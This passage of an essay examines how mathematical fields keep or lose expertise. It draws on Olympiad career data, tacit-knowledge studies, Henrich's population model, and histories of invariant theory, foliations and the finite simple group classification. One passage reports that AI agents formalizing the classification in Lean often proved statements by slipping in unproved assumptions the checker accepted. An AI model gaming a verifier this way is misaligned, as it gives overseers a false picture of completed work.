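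Early talent can still be a useful signal despite both findings. If 100 prodigies each have a 10% chance of reaching the top, and 10,000 other students each have a 0.5% chance, the top group will contain about 10 prodigies and 50 others. Five-sixths of the group would not be prodigies, even though each prodigy's chance of reaching it was 20 times higher. The negative association has a similar problem, since it compares only people who reached the top. People with weak early results have to improve enormously to enter that group, so the late developers in it will tend to look impressive. The review's 34,839 adult performers also came from 19 separate datasets, as Silicon Canals points out, and nobody had followed them as one group from childhood.

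The evidence from mathematics is better. In *Invisible Geniuses*, Agarwal and Gaule (2020) traced all 4,710 people who last competed in the International Mathematical Olympiad between 1981 and 2000. Contestants attempt six problems worth seven points each, for a maximum score of 42. The average was 16, with a standard deviation of 11. They matched the contestants to records of doctorates, publications and citations, and to lists of Fields medallists and of speakers at the International Congress of Mathematicians, where being invited to speak is an honour.

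They then compared contestants' later careers, controlling for the year of competition and the country. Each extra point was associated with a one percentage point higher chance of a mathematics PhD, 2.6% more publications and 4.3% more citations. The chance of speaking at the Congress rose by 0.1 percentage points per extra point, and the chance of a Fields Medal by 0.03 percentage points. Points on the harder problems were more predictive than points on the easier ones. A gold medallist was fifty times as likely to win a Fields Medal as someone with a PhD from one of the ten top-ranked mathematics departments.

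Agarwal and Gaulé (2018), in the working-paper version, tested whether the medal itself helped contestants' careers by comparing those who had just reached the score for a medal with those who had just missed it. The two groups' later careers did not differ, so the score seems to reflect something about the contestants themselves. That could be good teaching as much as inborn talent, and Agarwal and Gaulé take no position on which.

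The Olympiad is impressively good at identifying future top mathematicians. Former medallists won 14 of the 26 Fields Medals awarded between 1994 and 2018. Only 665 medallists in the sample earned a mathematics PhD, while 89,068 people earned one between 1990 and 2010. The periods don't quite match, but a group equal to less than 1% of those PhDs seems to have won the most famous prize in mathematics more than half the time. The Fields Medal favours early developers, though, because winners must be under 40.

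The other 12 Fields Medals went to people without an Olympiad medal. A country that had trained only its Olympiad medallists could have lost nearly half of its Fields-level mathematicians and would have had no way of knowing. Agarwal and Gaule stress that Olympiad success is not necessary for a research career. Olympiad problems have known solutions and a time limit of hours, whereas research also involves deciding which questions and concepts are worth pursuing. Students mostly show whether they can do that by trying it, after the field has already started paying to train them.

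National teams for the Olympiad usually come through regional and national competitions, which need pupils to enter and teachers to prepare them. If fewer schools took part, the Olympiad would still award about the same number of medals each year, but the medallists would come from a smaller pool.

Good selection justifies training fewer people than random selection would, and a ministry that rejects its weakest applicants probably loses few future leaders. But even good selection doesn't justify training only the few who look exceptional at eighteen, and the field still needs teachers and readers.

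### Talent that never reaches the field

A field can lose able people even when training places are not cut. Agarwal and Gaule also compared contestants with the same Olympiad score from countries at different income levels. Those from low-income countries were 16 percentage points less likely to earn a mathematics PhD than those from high-income countries, and about half as likely to earn one from a top department. They produced 34% fewer publications and received 56% fewer citations.

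Those two percentages are approximate. The regression uses the logarithm of publications plus one, which keeps people with no papers in the sample, and Agarwal and Gaule read its coefficient of −0.337 directly as 34%. The usual conversion gives about 29%. The gap is large either way, and middle-income countries have smaller gaps. Agarwal and Gaule estimate that if contestants from all these countries had matched those from rich ones, the whole group would have produced about 10% more publications and received 17% more citations.

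The cause is less certain. Contestants from poorer countries may have trained harder for the same score, cared more about using it to enter a good university than about mathematics, or needed better-paid work. The 2018 version points to weak local training. The difference came mainly from contestants earning fewer PhDs at home, especially where the home country had little mathematical research, and they didn't make up for it by studying abroad. Medallists from poorer countries were no more likely to be found in other academic subjects or in visible industry jobs, although the industry data were incomplete. If local training is the main cause, a few fellowships for people already identified through the Olympiad could be a cheap way to add to the frontier community.

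Many more people never reach an Olympiad. High-income countries have about 15% of the world's population but supplied 48% of the contestants and 64% of the gold medallists. The limit of six per team complicates the comparison, since China can send no more people than Norway, but mathematical potential is unlikely to be distributed so unevenly.

Alex Bell and colleagues found a similar pattern within the United States in *Who Becomes an Inventor in America?* (2019), which used patents to identify inventors. Agarwal and Gaule report from the study that children from the richest 1% of families were ten times as likely to become inventors as children from families below the median income, and that children born in Massachusetts were five times as likely as those born in Alabama. Children's mathematics scores at about age eight also predicted who would patent. Bell and colleagues used the term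 "lost Einsteins" for people who might have become inventors but did not, and argued that many of them had lacked contact with inventors as children.

The income gap is far larger than the one among Olympiad contestants, but Bell and colleagues studied all children, whereas every contestant had already overcome most of the early obstacles. Getting a patent is also much easier than doing frontier research, so we can't use the tenfold figure to estimate how many great mathematicians a country is missing. Still, it suggests that a country can enlarge its effective pool without adding doctoral places, by reaching children who would never have applied.

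### Why it matters who leaves

The calculations for random cuts assume that the people who leave resemble the people who stay. That may be wrong, because the most able mathematicians can also get the best offers elsewhere.

If 1,000 people leave the field of 10,000 at random, it loses between one and two of its 13.5 exceptional members. But if employers make their best offers to the most able people, and half of the exceptional members are among the 1,000 who leave, it loses nearly seven. That shrinks the frontier community as much as randomly losing half the field would, even though the field has shrunk by only 10%. By contrast, the 5,000 least able people could leave without removing anyone from the frontier.

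The Olympiad data give some evidence on which case is more realistic. Higher scorers were more likely to take a mathematics PhD, so the field kept a larger share of the ablest contestants than of the others. Even so, only 145 of the roughly 380 gold medallists in the sample earned one. Some of the rest must have done valuable work in other subjects or in business, perhaps to everybody else's benefit. These contestants mostly chose their careers in the 1980s, 1990s and early 2000s, and the appeal of mathematics relative to other careers may have changed since then.

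A survey of how many young mathematicians are considering leaving is hard to interpret without some idea of how able those people are and what else they could do. A surplus of PhDs lets departments fill every vacancy after a wave of departures, but the people they hire may not be as good as the ones who left.

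## How research skill passes between people and how many carriers it needs

Choosing able students helps a field only if somebody can train them. If books contained everything a researcher needs to know, newcomers could rebuild a field from its books even after almost everyone had left it. The case for keeping many practitioners as teachers therefore depends on how much research skill the books leave out, and on how many people must have that skill for it to survive.

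### What laser builders could not learn from papers

The chemist Michael Polanyi introduced the idea of tacit knowledge, which he summed up as "we can know more than we can tell." One of his examples was riding a bicycle. A cyclist who starts to fall to the left steers left, which pushes the bicycle upright again. Hardly any cyclists can state this rule, and a beginner who memorizes it will still fall off.

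In *The TEA Set* (1974), the sociologist Harry Collins looked for knowledge of this kind in physics by following the spread of the TEA laser, a gas laser that works at atmospheric pressure. A Canadian defence laboratory announced it in 1970. The equipment cost between £500 and £2,000, and anyone who had already built the simpler version could build another in a few days. In the summer of 1971, Collins found seven British laboratories that had built a TEA laser or were trying to, and interviewed people at all of them.

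Nobody Collins spoke to had built a working laser from written sources alone, although several had tried. The laboratories that succeeded had visited or telephoned one with a working laser, or had exchanged staff with it. In four of the 12 transfers of know-how that Collins mapped, somebody had gone to work at the other laboratory for a time. Even after a visit, many laboratories failed at first and had to go back with more questions. Collins also heard of two failed attempts to learn from someone who had all the details but had never built the laser.

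In Physics Today's *Q&A*, Collins gives an example of what the visitors learned. A circuit diagram shows a wire between a large capacitor and the laser's top electrode, but not how long the wire should be. Someone working from the diagram would naturally put the heavy capacitor on the bench, which would make the wire too long for the laser to work. Someone who had seen a working laser would build a frame to hold the capacitor close to the electrode. People also learned through contact what they could ignore. One laboratory received equations for the shape of the electrodes, got the impression that the shape had to be very precise, and found the electrodes impossible to make. Another British laboratory filed its electrodes roughly to shape, an American one used lengths of aluminium banister rail, and both lasers worked.

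Some of this missing knowledge was secret rather than tacit. A member of the Canadian laboratory told Collins that a published article is "never enough to enable anyone else to do it". Rival laboratories answered visitors' questions but avoided volunteering anything. Once somebody knows that the wire must be short, they can write that down in one sentence, but the early articles couldn't include every such detail because the builders didn't yet know which ones mattered. Collins acknowledged that a new experimental technique was an unusually good place to find tacit knowledge. As a technique matures, its users can write more of it down.

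Research skills can take a long time to pass between people. Russian physicists measured the quality factor of sapphire, which describes how slowly a vibrating crystal loses energy, about 20 years before anyone in the West could repeat the result. *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire* (Collins, 2001) reports that Western researchers succeeded only in the summer of 1999, and that the difficulty of passing on tacit knowledge caused at least part of the delay.

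### Thurston on what mathematicians know together

William Thurston, a geometer who won the Fields Medal in 1982, thought that papers leave out some of what a reader needs even in mathematics, where there is no equipment to build. In *On proof and progress in mathematics* (1994), he argued that mathematicians produce human understanding, and that theorems are only part of it. Someone who understands the derivative of a function, for example, can think of it as the slope of a curve, as a speed, as the best straight-line approximation near a point, or as a formal statement about small quantities. Thurston remembered learning each of these separately and working to reconcile them. Much of the difference between them disappears when a textbook turns them into precise definitions.

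Thurston described how ideas take longer to explain in more formal settings. One specialist can often explain a new proof to another in minutes. The same proof takes an hour in a lecture, and in print it fills 15 or 20 pages that take a specialist hours or days to read. In conversation, people draw, gesture and skip whatever the listener already knows. In print, the writer has to translate a mental picture into symbols for the reader to translate back.

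How long an explanation takes also depends on what background the audience already shares. At a workshop in 1980, Thurston could explain some parts of a proof to topologists in two minutes, while analysts needed an hour's lecture before they could begin to follow. For other parts, it was the topologists who needed the hour's lecture. Still other parts should have taken two minutes but needed at least an hour, because nobody there had the background.

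As a graduate student at Berkeley, Thurston was surprised to find that specialists relied on results nobody had written down. People in the field also knew that some published theorems were false, which someone who had only the library would not have known. When Thurston asked about a doubtful result, someone could supply a proof or say who had one. Thurston concluded that the knowledge was in the minds and relationships of people working on a topic, and that "the written documents were not really primary".

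This is one mathematician's testimony. Arthur Jaffe and Frank Quinn had criticized Thurston for announcing a great insight without ever publishing a full proof, and *Mathematical Illustration* (2026) points out that people who quote his essay often forget he was defending his own work. In *Response to comments on "Theoretical mathematics"*, Jaffe and Quinn replied that Thurston might manage with informal explanations, but that he had extraordinary ability and should be careful about assuming others could do the same. Thurston also accepted that documents come much closer to conveying the knowledge in some algebraic subjects than in geometry, where ideas are hard to put on paper.

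Jaffe and Quinn's objection is a good argument for writing full proofs, but it doesn't show that full proofs would be enough. When Thurston began sending out notes on three-dimensional spaces, the mailing list grew to about 1,200 people. People around the world formed seminars to study the notes, and many reported spending three weeks on the details of a single section. Written notes let one person teach far more people than a lecture could, but many readers still needed a group to work through them with.

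Thurston later put the point more strongly: "Mathematics only exists in a living community of mathematicians" (quoted in *W. P. Thurston and French mathematics*, 2019). Taken literally, this defines mathematics in a way that excludes an unread proof. The practical question is how hard it would be for later readers to recover a subject from its books. Thurston was fairly hopeful about this in the 1994 essay, because young mathematicians keep rediscovering insights that the written versions leave out.

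### What a student gets from an adviser

A doctoral student has to learn which results are safe to use, how much detail a proof needs, and what specialists picture when they write a page of symbols. Papers mostly record finished arguments, so they seldom explain why an obvious approach fails or whether a problem is the right size for a thesis. An adviser can answer such questions in a few minutes. Students may never pick up what they miss at this stage. Thurston thought that mathematicians usually give up on understanding even the basic concepts of neighbouring subfields if they didn't meet those concepts in graduate school.

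If advisers matter, students of different advisers should have different careers. Malmgren, Ottino and Amaral tested this in *The role of mentorship on protégé performance* (2010), using the Mathematics Genealogy Project, a database of who supervised whom. They counted the doctoral students trained by each of 7,259 mathematicians who graduated between 1900 and 1960. This count doesn't measure research quality, but the two are related. Mathematicians who trained more students also published more, and members of the US National Academy of Sciences trained many more students than other mathematicians did.

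Malmgren and colleagues made 1,000 random versions of the family tree to find out what chance alone would produce. Each version kept everyone's graduation date and number of students but shuffled who had supervised whom. In the real tree, students whose advisers trained fewer than three people went on to train 37% more students than expected. Among students whose advisers trained ten or more, those from the first third of the adviser's career trained 29% more than expected, and those from the last third trained 31% fewer.

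One explanation is that popular advisers have less time for each student as their careers go on, while advisers with only one or two students can give them more attention. But students also choose their advisers. Those who most want an academic career may look for rising researchers, while less ambitious students join people who are already famous. Gaps in the database could also account for some of the 37%. Students who never supervised anyone are probably the most likely to be missing from a genealogy, so an adviser who had five students might appear to have had only the two who succeeded.

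If lack of attention is the main cause, a field can't replace many advisers with a few very busy ones and expect equally good results. The genealogy can't establish whether it is the main cause, because nobody assigned students to advisers at random. Sudden dismissals of professors provide better evidence.

### A model of how many learners a skill needs

The anthropologist Joseph Henrich proposed a way to calculate how many people it takes to preserve a skill. In his model, from *Demography and Cultural Evolution* (2004), *N* people in each generation learn a skill by trying to copy the most skilled person in the generation before. Most end up worse than that person, but a few do better through luck or a useful mistake.

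Henrich assumes that the learners' results follow a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve with a longer tail on the high side. Its peak lies α below the skill of the person they copied, so α is the typical copying loss. The parameter β measures how widely the results spread. The average result lies γβ above the peak, where γ is a constant of about 0.577.

Suppose the peak for the current generation is at *a*, so its average skill is *a* + γβ. The chance that one person's skill is below some level *x* is

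exp(−e^(−(*x* − *a*)/β))

The chance that all *N* people are below *x* is this quantity raised to the power *N*, which gives the same formula with *a* + β ln *N* in place of *a*. The best person's skill therefore follows the same curve, moved up by β ln *N*, and its expected value is *a* + β ln *N* + γβ.

The next generation copies that person. Its peak is α lower and its average is γβ above the peak, so its average skill is *a* + β ln *N* + 2γβ − α. Subtracting the current average gives

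change in average skill = −α + β(γ + ln *N*)

Copying loss pulls the average down, and having more learners pushes it up, because the best of a large group is further ahead of the rest. The skill holds steady or improves only if

*N* ≥ exp(α/β − γ)

If the typical loss is seven times the spread (α/β = 7), the threshold is exp(6.423), or about 616 people. The table shows how quickly the threshold rises for skills that are harder to copy.

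| α/β | Learners needed | Change per generation with 1,000 learners | Change per generation with 500 learners |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 83 | +2.48β | +1.79β |
| 7 | 616 | +0.48β | −0.21β |
| 8 | 1,674 | −0.52β | −1.21β |
| 9 | 4,550 | −1.52β | −2.21β |

In Henrich's model, halving the number of learners always lowers the change in average skill per generation by 0.69β. When a field trains fewer people, the expected ability of its best member falls only slightly, but the loss recurs every generation. With α/β at 7, a skill that slowly improves among 1,000 people slowly decays among 500. More variety among learners, represented by a larger β, reduces the number needed to maintain the skill, because learners who all make the same mistakes can't surpass the person they copied.

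Henrich had no measurements of α or β for any real skill, and hoped experiments would provide them. The figure of 616 illustrates the formula and is not an estimate for toolmaking, let alone mathematics.

### Tasmania

Henrich built the model to explain the history of Tasmania, which rising seas cut off from mainland Australia between 12,000 and 10,000 years ago. When Europeans arrived, Tasmanians used about 24 kinds of tool. Aboriginal Australians across the strait had almost all of these and hundreds more. At the Rocky Cape site, archaeologists found three stone tools for every bone tool in layers about 7,000 years old, and 15 for every bone tool in layers about 4,000 years old. Bone tools disappeared about 3,500 years ago. Stone tools became somewhat finer over the same period.

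About 4,000 people lived in Tasmania at the time of contact. Henrich excluded children and older people, allowed for men and women learning different skills, and estimated that there were 800 to 1,000 learners. The formula implies that 800 learners can keep any skill with α/β below about 7.3 but will gradually lose harder ones. That would explain why simple stone tools improved while harder technologies disappeared.

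Vaesen, Collard and colleagues (2016), in *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity*, dispute the evidence from Tasmania. They argue that bone points are the only artefacts Tasmanians are known to have stopped making, and that these were easy to make by breaking a long bone and rubbing the end on a rough surface. Tasmanians went on making woven baskets and seaworthy bark canoes, which were harder. If that is correct, Tasmania is a poor example of a small population losing its most difficult skills.

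In *Understanding cumulative cultural evolution*, Henrich, Boyd and colleagues replied to other parts of the critique but left Tasmania for a separate paper. They said that little in the theory depended on Tasmania. That may be true, but the Tasmanian case made the theory famous, and without it the argument rests mainly on experiments and comparisons between societies.

### Experiments with small groups

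Maxime Derex and colleagues tested the idea in 2013 with a computer game. According to Science News Explores' *Bigger groups make better tools*, they put 366 male students in groups of 2, 4, 8 or 16. The players saw how to draw a simple arrowhead and a more complicated fishing net, then tried to copy or improve the designs. Larger groups were more likely to keep both skills and to improve them.

Andersson and Read (2014), in *Group size and cultural complexity*, reanalysed the data and concluded that larger groups had done worse. Derex (2014), in *Derex et al. reply*, answered that the reanalysis had confused individual performance with group performance. By the last round, a single player had an estimated 80% chance of making only the simple arrowhead. If players act independently, the chance that at least one still makes nets is 1 − 0.8² = 36% in a pair and 1 − 0.8¹⁶ = 97% in a group of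 16. The results fitted that pattern. Individual players did slightly better in larger groups, but the difference was not statistically significant. Large groups kept the difficult skill mostly because they had more people who might remember it.

In *Sociality influences cultural complexity* (2014), Muthukrishna, Shulman and colleagues let each participant learn from either one or five members of the previous laboratory "generation". Over ten generations, skill with an image-editing program improved among participants with five teachers but not among those with one. In a second experiment, which began with trained experts in tying knots, skill declined faster when each learner had only one teacher. These experiments are closer to a doctoral student's situation than Henrich's model is, and they suggest that having several teachers helps even if none of them is exceptional.

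Other results are mixed. In *An experimental demonstration of the effect of group size on cultural accumulation*, Kempe and Mesoudi had 80 people solve jigsaw puzzles and found a benefit from larger groups. But in *Increasing population size can inhibit cumulative cultural evolution*, Fay, De Kleine and colleagues (2019) asked people to build paper planes and found that the smallest populations improved most. All of these tasks are simple enough to learn in a laboratory session, so the results are weak evidence about skills that take years to acquire.

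### The argument about who copies whom

Vaesen and colleagues also object that real learners don't all copy the best person. In their simulations, larger populations gain no advantage if children learn only from their parents or if everyone copies the most common method. They add that a community can make up for the loss of gifted people by practising more. They cite eight studies that compared population size with at least one other possible influence on the complexity of a society's tools, such as environmental risk, and population size had an effect in only two of them.

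Henrich and colleagues reply that people in small societies usually learn first from their parents and then from somebody more successful. Henrich's original paper allowed for this. If a fraction *p* of learning comes from the best person and the rest from parents, the formula for the change in skill is multiplied by *p*, and the threshold stays the same. This holds only if children lose no skill, on average, when they copy their parents. Even if they lose as much as other learners, those who copy the best person could sustain the skill by themselves. If half of learners did so, the threshold would at most double, from 616 to about 1,230. The model is therefore less fragile than Vaesen and colleagues suggest, as long as some learners can recognize skill and get access to the people who have it.

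Henrich and colleagues reply that most of the eight studies counted the wrong people. The theory concerns everyone who shares information, and a census of one village or language group misses the neighbours its members learn from. This is reasonable, but it makes the theory much harder to test, because researchers rarely know how much contact ancient groups had.

### What changes when a community has libraries

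Querbes, Vaesen and Houkes (2014) write in *Complexity and Demographic Explanations of Cumulative Culture* that some researchers have applied similar models to scientific progress since the late nineteenth century. Querbes and colleagues found that population matters much less if complexity means how much a technology's parts depend on one another, rather than how hard the technology is to copy.

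A more basic difficulty is that learners in Henrich's model can copy only living people. A library keeps the best explanation available after its author has died, so a weak generation need not pass on its own mistakes. Writing also reduces copying loss. If good textbooks cut α/β from 7 to 4, the threshold falls from 616 learners to about 31. But textbooks might also make people think more alike, which would lower β and raise the threshold again.

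Many specialities in mathematics last for decades with only a few dozen active researchers. If their threshold were in the hundreds, they would all be decaying. So either their α/β is below about 4, or the model doesn't describe them.

In the model, one person can also teach everybody. The mathematicians in the records that Malmgren and colleagues studied fell into two groups, one averaging about ten doctoral students over a career and the other fewer than one. Lectures and notes, like Thurston's, reach many more people than close supervision can. A mathematical speciality is therefore more likely to be limited by the number of people able and willing to teach it than by the chance of producing an exceptional copy.

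The reasoning behind Derex's result may suit such a speciality better than Henrich's formula. Suppose each expert has a 50% chance of training a capable successor before retiring. The chance that none of them does is 25% with two experts, about 3% with five, and about 0.1% with ten. By this calculation, a speciality with ten experts is nearly as safe as one with a hundred. But the calculation assumes that experts succeed or fail independently, and a funding cut or a change in fashion can stop all ten from finding students at once.

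Each speciality needs about this many people of its own. If a field had 200 specialities and each needed ten teachers, it would need 2,000 people, or fewer if some could teach more than one subject. A field with 3,500 researchers could therefore look large enough while several of its specialities each depended on one person near retirement. If those people left without training successors, the chance of reviving their subjects from books would depend on how much they had written down and whether anyone still had the training to read it.

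## Fields that lost their experts

Invariant theory was one of the busiest parts of algebra in the late nineteenth century, but by the middle of the twentieth hardly anyone specialized in it. Newcomers stopped entering the theory of foliations in the 1970s. The people who had classified the finite simple groups began to retire before anyone had rewritten their enormous proof. The US government similarly lost expertise in a material for nuclear warheads, and auditors recorded part of what it cost to recover.

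### Invariant theory

An invariant is an expression in a polynomial's coefficients that keeps its value when the variables change in certain ways. Take the polynomial *ax*² + 2*bxy* + *cy*² and replace *x* with *x* + *ky*. The first coefficient is still *a*, but *b* becomes *b* + *ak*, and *c* becomes *c* + 2*bk* + *ak*². The quantity *b*² − *ac* stays the same:

(*b* + *ak*)² − *a*(*c* + 2*bk* + *ak*²) = *b*² − *ac*

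Arthur Cayley and James Joseph Sylvester in Britain and Paul Gordan in Germany spent decades finding such expressions for more complicated polynomials. They wanted to know whether a finite list of invariants would always generate all the others. In 1868 Gordan proved that it would for polynomials of this type in two variables, using a method that also produced the list. In 1890 David Hilbert proved it for any number of variables without producing the list. In the traditional story, the subject died after Hilbert solved its main problem.

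In *The Last Invariant Theorists* (1967), the sociologist Charles Fisher studied the careers of British, American and German specialists and argued that invariant theory declined because they failed to produce successors. British universities did not award PhDs until after the First World War, and Alfred Young, one of the ablest of the later British specialists, was rector of an Essex village for 30 years. Sylvester taught a group of research students at Johns Hopkins but left in 1883. Gordan's most famous student, Emmy Noether, wrote a thesis on invariants in 1907 and then turned to abstract algebra.

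Fisher thought mathematics was especially vulnerable to this kind of loss. A retiring physics professor's successor will probably work on somewhat similar problems, but a mathematics professor's successor may work on something completely different. A few scattered professors can therefore keep a speciality going more easily in physics than in mathematics.

A great theorem doesn't have to end a subject. Fisher's example was Kurt Gödel's proof that Hilbert's plan to prove mathematics complete and consistent could not succeed. Hilbert and others kept working in logic because it had plenty of other questions. Some invariant theorists also carried on long after 1890. Herbert Turnbull, one of the British specialists Fisher studied, lived until 1961.

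A shortage of students is still hard to distinguish from a shortage of good problems. Able students may have avoided invariant theory because Hilbert had already solved the problem that would have made them famous. Britain lacked research training well before Hilbert's proof, which supports Fisher, but Germany had plenty of research students and they chose other subjects. Fisher added that mathematicians argue about whether a subject is exhausted or too computational, and that the argument in effect ends only when one side disappears. If so, the remaining mathematicians will tend to record that the lost subject had run out of ideas, whether or not it had.

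Other scholars questioned whether invariant theory had died at all. A reviewer of Fisher's earlier paper, *The death of a mathematical theory* (1966), found no sign that Fisher had studied the original sources. The reviewer also complained that the paper never compared invariant theory with other subjects, such as the calculus of variations, which had stopped being a separate subject because functional analysis had absorbed it. In the reviewer's opinion, other disciplines had likewise taken over essential parts of invariant theory, and nobody could now pose its problems in nineteenth-century terms. The historian Karen Parshall questioned the death in the title of *The One-Hundredth Anniversary of the Death of Invariant Theory?* (1990).

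The reviewer did think that mathematicians had forgotten one thing, the symbolic method. This was a way of calculating with a polynomial as if it were a power of something simpler. For the quadratic above, the user writes (α₁*x* + α₂*y*)², so that α₁² stands for *a*, α₁α₂ for *b* and α₂² for *c*. A second pair of symbols, β₁ and β₂, stands for the same coefficients. Then

(α₁β₂ − α₂β₁)² = *ac* − 2*b*² + *ac* = −2(*b*² − *ac*)

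so the invariant comes straight out of a simple determinant. The reviewer thought the method would have died anyway, because it had too few uses, but could imagine a genius adapting it to new ones.

Invariant theory had already revived by the time Joseph Kung and Gian-Carlo Rota rebuilt its symbolic method in modern algebra in 1984. David Mumford's *Geometric Invariant Theory*, which drew on a paper Hilbert published in 1893, came out in 1965, a year before Fisher's paper about the theory's death. Books and journals had preserved enough of the earlier work for mathematicians to use it after gaps of about 70 and 90 years. But Mumford and Rota had also learned neighbouring parts of mathematics from people who practised them. We can't know how much sooner the revival would have come if a few more specialists had trained students.

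### Foliations

A foliation divides a space into thin layers that never cross, like the pages of a closed book. When William Thurston began working on foliations as a graduate student, the subject interested topologists, geometers and people who studied dynamical systems. He quickly proved several major theorems, including one that establishes exactly which spaces have a foliation. Within a couple of years, Thurston recalled in his 1994 essay "On Proof and Progress in Mathematics", mathematicians were advising one another to stay out of the subject because he was "cleaning it out". Graduate students stopped choosing it, and Thurston soon moved on as well.

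Thurston thought foliation theory still had many interesting questions that looked approachable. He believed people had left partly because his papers were too hard to learn from. The papers presented conclusions he had reached after long reflection, and they relied on background that not all specialists in such a young subject shared. For example, his remark that a quantity called the Godbillon–Vey invariant measures "the helical wobble of a foliation" mystified most readers.

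Thurston also blamed the way mathematicians give credit. He had assumed that people in the field wanted answers, so he supplied them as fast as he could. He came to think that they wanted to understand the mathematics for themselves and to have theorems of their own to prove, since their careers depended on proving them.

Thurston also wrote in the essay that most mathematicians have trouble staying excited about a subject without colleagues who share their excitement, even when their own work is going well. This suggests that each departure gives the rest another reason to leave, so such an exodus could sustain itself. The subject would then have something like the minimum size described in the strong form of the claim, and it could fall below that size while its best researcher was still producing excellent work.

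By 1994, Thurston thought that few mathematicians understood the theory of foliations as well as specialists had in its heyday, although parts of it were thriving. He also thought neighbouring subjects would have advanced much faster if people had kept working on foliations. He was recalling a field he had worked in, and had no figures for how many people left or what they did instead. Some may have moved to more fashionable subjects.

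When Thurston moved on to three-dimensional spaces, he changed how he published. He conjectured that all such spaces have a certain kind of geometric structure, and proved it for a large class of them. He then spent most of his time explaining the background and ways of thinking behind the result, and was slow to publish everything he could prove. That left other people room to find their own proofs and get credit for them. He wanted to avoid presenting "an unassailable and hard-to-learn theory with no practitioners to keep it alive".

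By 1994 quite a number of mathematicians had a working understanding of the new subject. Thurston credited much of this to his change of approach, but a comparison of two subjects is weak evidence, especially since he was more famous by the time of the second and fame attracts students. The approach also had drawbacks. The papers containing the substance of his proof drew almost no response, few people worked through the harder parts of his notes until much later, and he regretted not publishing more. In 2012 he wrote that revolutions in mathematics are not self-sustaining and "depend very heavily on the community of mathematicians", according to *W. P. Thurston and French mathematics*.

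### The classification of finite simple groups

A group is a collection of symmetries, such as the 24 rotations that leave a cube looking the same. Finite groups break down into simple groups, much as whole numbers break down into primes. The classification of finite simple groups is a complete list of them, with 18 infinite families and 26 exceptions called sporadic groups. About 100 mathematicians wrote the original proof in more than 500 articles totaling roughly 15,000 pages, according to Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026).

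Daniel Gorenstein, who had laid out a 16-step plan in 1972 for proving the classification of finite simple groups, announced in 1983 that the proof was complete, but it had a large gap. Michael Aschbacher and Stephen Smith closed the gap in 2004 with another 1,221 pages, and a further correction followed in 2008, according to 机器之心's *数十agent，24天挑战数学界巨型工程，还揪出40年前漏洞* (2026), a Chinese news report. Anyone who used the theorem between 1983 and 2004 relied on an incomplete proof. Remmert and Waldecker's *Big mathematics* treats the classification as an example of how mathematics passes between generations and how much it relies on trust and consensus.

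The announcement also gave students little reason to spend years learning the proof. Gorenstein, Richard Lyons and Ronald Solomon therefore began a second proof, to put the whole argument into one series of books while people who knew it could still help. Gorenstein died in 1992, two years before the first volume appeared. The project was only partly complete when Thomas (2015) described it in *Rewriting the enormous theorem*. The tenth volume came out in 2023, and the series was still not finished.

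In October 2026, Axiom Math released a complete, computer-checked proof of the classification of finite simple groups, written in Lean. Its staff directed dozens of AI agents, which wrote 43.1 million lines of code in 24 days. Fifteen people had taken six years, from 2006 to 2012, to formalize the Feit–Thompson theorem, one 255-page step in the classification. As recently as September 2026, a member of a Tsinghua University team that had formalized four of the theorems with AI said that the full classification was still a huge distance away (韩, 2026, *AI写下近百万行代码，挑战核验规模庞大的数学证明工程*).

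The agents needed much direction. 机器之心 reports that Axiom's staff first drew up a plan with 108 milestones and about 380 tasks. Early on, agents often proved a statement only by adding an assumption that nobody had proved. Lean accepted these proofs, as it had in the attempts on the Erdős disproof, and the staff had to delete tens of thousands of lines that relied on them. On 13 October the agents produced code all day but finished only one stage of the proof. The staff then divided the remaining problems into smaller pieces and made the agents explain how the pieces would fit together. *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*, by Cureton, Ilin and colleagues, lists 31 human contributors, eight of them for mathematics.

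The project found many mistakes in the published proof, mostly misprints, errors in tables or missing conditions, but 34 were more noteworthy. In the work they had published to close the gap, Aschbacher and Smith included a lemma that two quantities were always equal. The agents found a group for which one quantity was 1 and the other was 2. Replacing the equality with an inequality corrected the lemma, but a later argument relied on the equality, so the team had to extend an earlier part of the proof to cover the affected cases.

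The most serious problem was in John Walter's 1986 proof of the unbalanced group theorem. The theorem classifies the unbalanced groups, and the larger proof uses it to show that the list of simple groups is complete. Cook (2026) defines these groups in *The Unbalanced Group Theorem*. For a group *G*, let *O*(*G*) be its largest normal subgroup with an odd number of elements. (A subgroup is normal if the group can be divided by it to get a smaller group.) Let *t* be an element that is its own inverse, such as a half-turn, and let *C*(*t*) be the set of elements that give the same result whether applied before or after *t*. The group is unbalanced if *O*(*C*(*t*)) is not contained in *O*(*G*) for some such *t*.

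Walter had assumed that a certain operation on groups in one family would always produce simple groups from the same family. The agents found that it could turn the group PSL₂(49) into PSL₂(7), which is not in that family, so Walter's proof didn't work, although the theorem was true.

Axiom consulted Lyons and Solomon about repairing the proof. A theory that Solomon had proposed in 1976 suggested a new route, and the agents then found and proved the extra theorem it required. If the repair had been attempted twenty years later, there might have been nobody like Solomon to ask. However, Axiom's mathematicians later found a shorter repair that used only methods from the original proof, so people who had never worked on the classification might have been able to recover the argument from the literature. But Axiom's mathematicians already knew that the theorem was true and where the old proof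 failed.

Walter's mistake went uncorrected for 40 years, and for most of that time many of the people who built the proof were alive and active. Having the experts around therefore did not ensure that the proof was correct. Thurston observed in 1994 that mathematicians are usually not very good at checking whether a proof is formally correct, but are good at sensing where an argument may be weak. The classification fits his first claim better than his second, because the experts were right about the theorem but missed the flaw in a proof it depended on.

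Formalization now preserves the correctness of the classification without the experts. Lean code written by AI is important evidence once someone has run certain tests on it, according to Xena's blog post on how to read such claims, *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). Axiom's final proof contains no placeholders, relies only on Lean's standard axioms, and will still be correct after everyone who worked on the original has died.

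It is less clear whether the code preserves understanding. Someone who read one line per second for eight hours a day would need four years to finish, and would learn why each step is valid but not why anyone thought of trying it. But the code states every condition explicitly, and an online map shows which earlier results each theorem depends on. Newcomers can therefore be sure that nothing is missing, which they never could with the journals. This removes one of the barriers Thurston described in foliations, where readers had to guess at the background.

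A 35-page paper on the unbalanced group theorem is the part of the project most like an ordinary mathematical explanation. Somebody still needs to explain the rest of the proof, and the unfinished second proof may help more with that than with checking the theorem. AI systems may also help people learn from the code.

### Nuclear weapons and Fogbank

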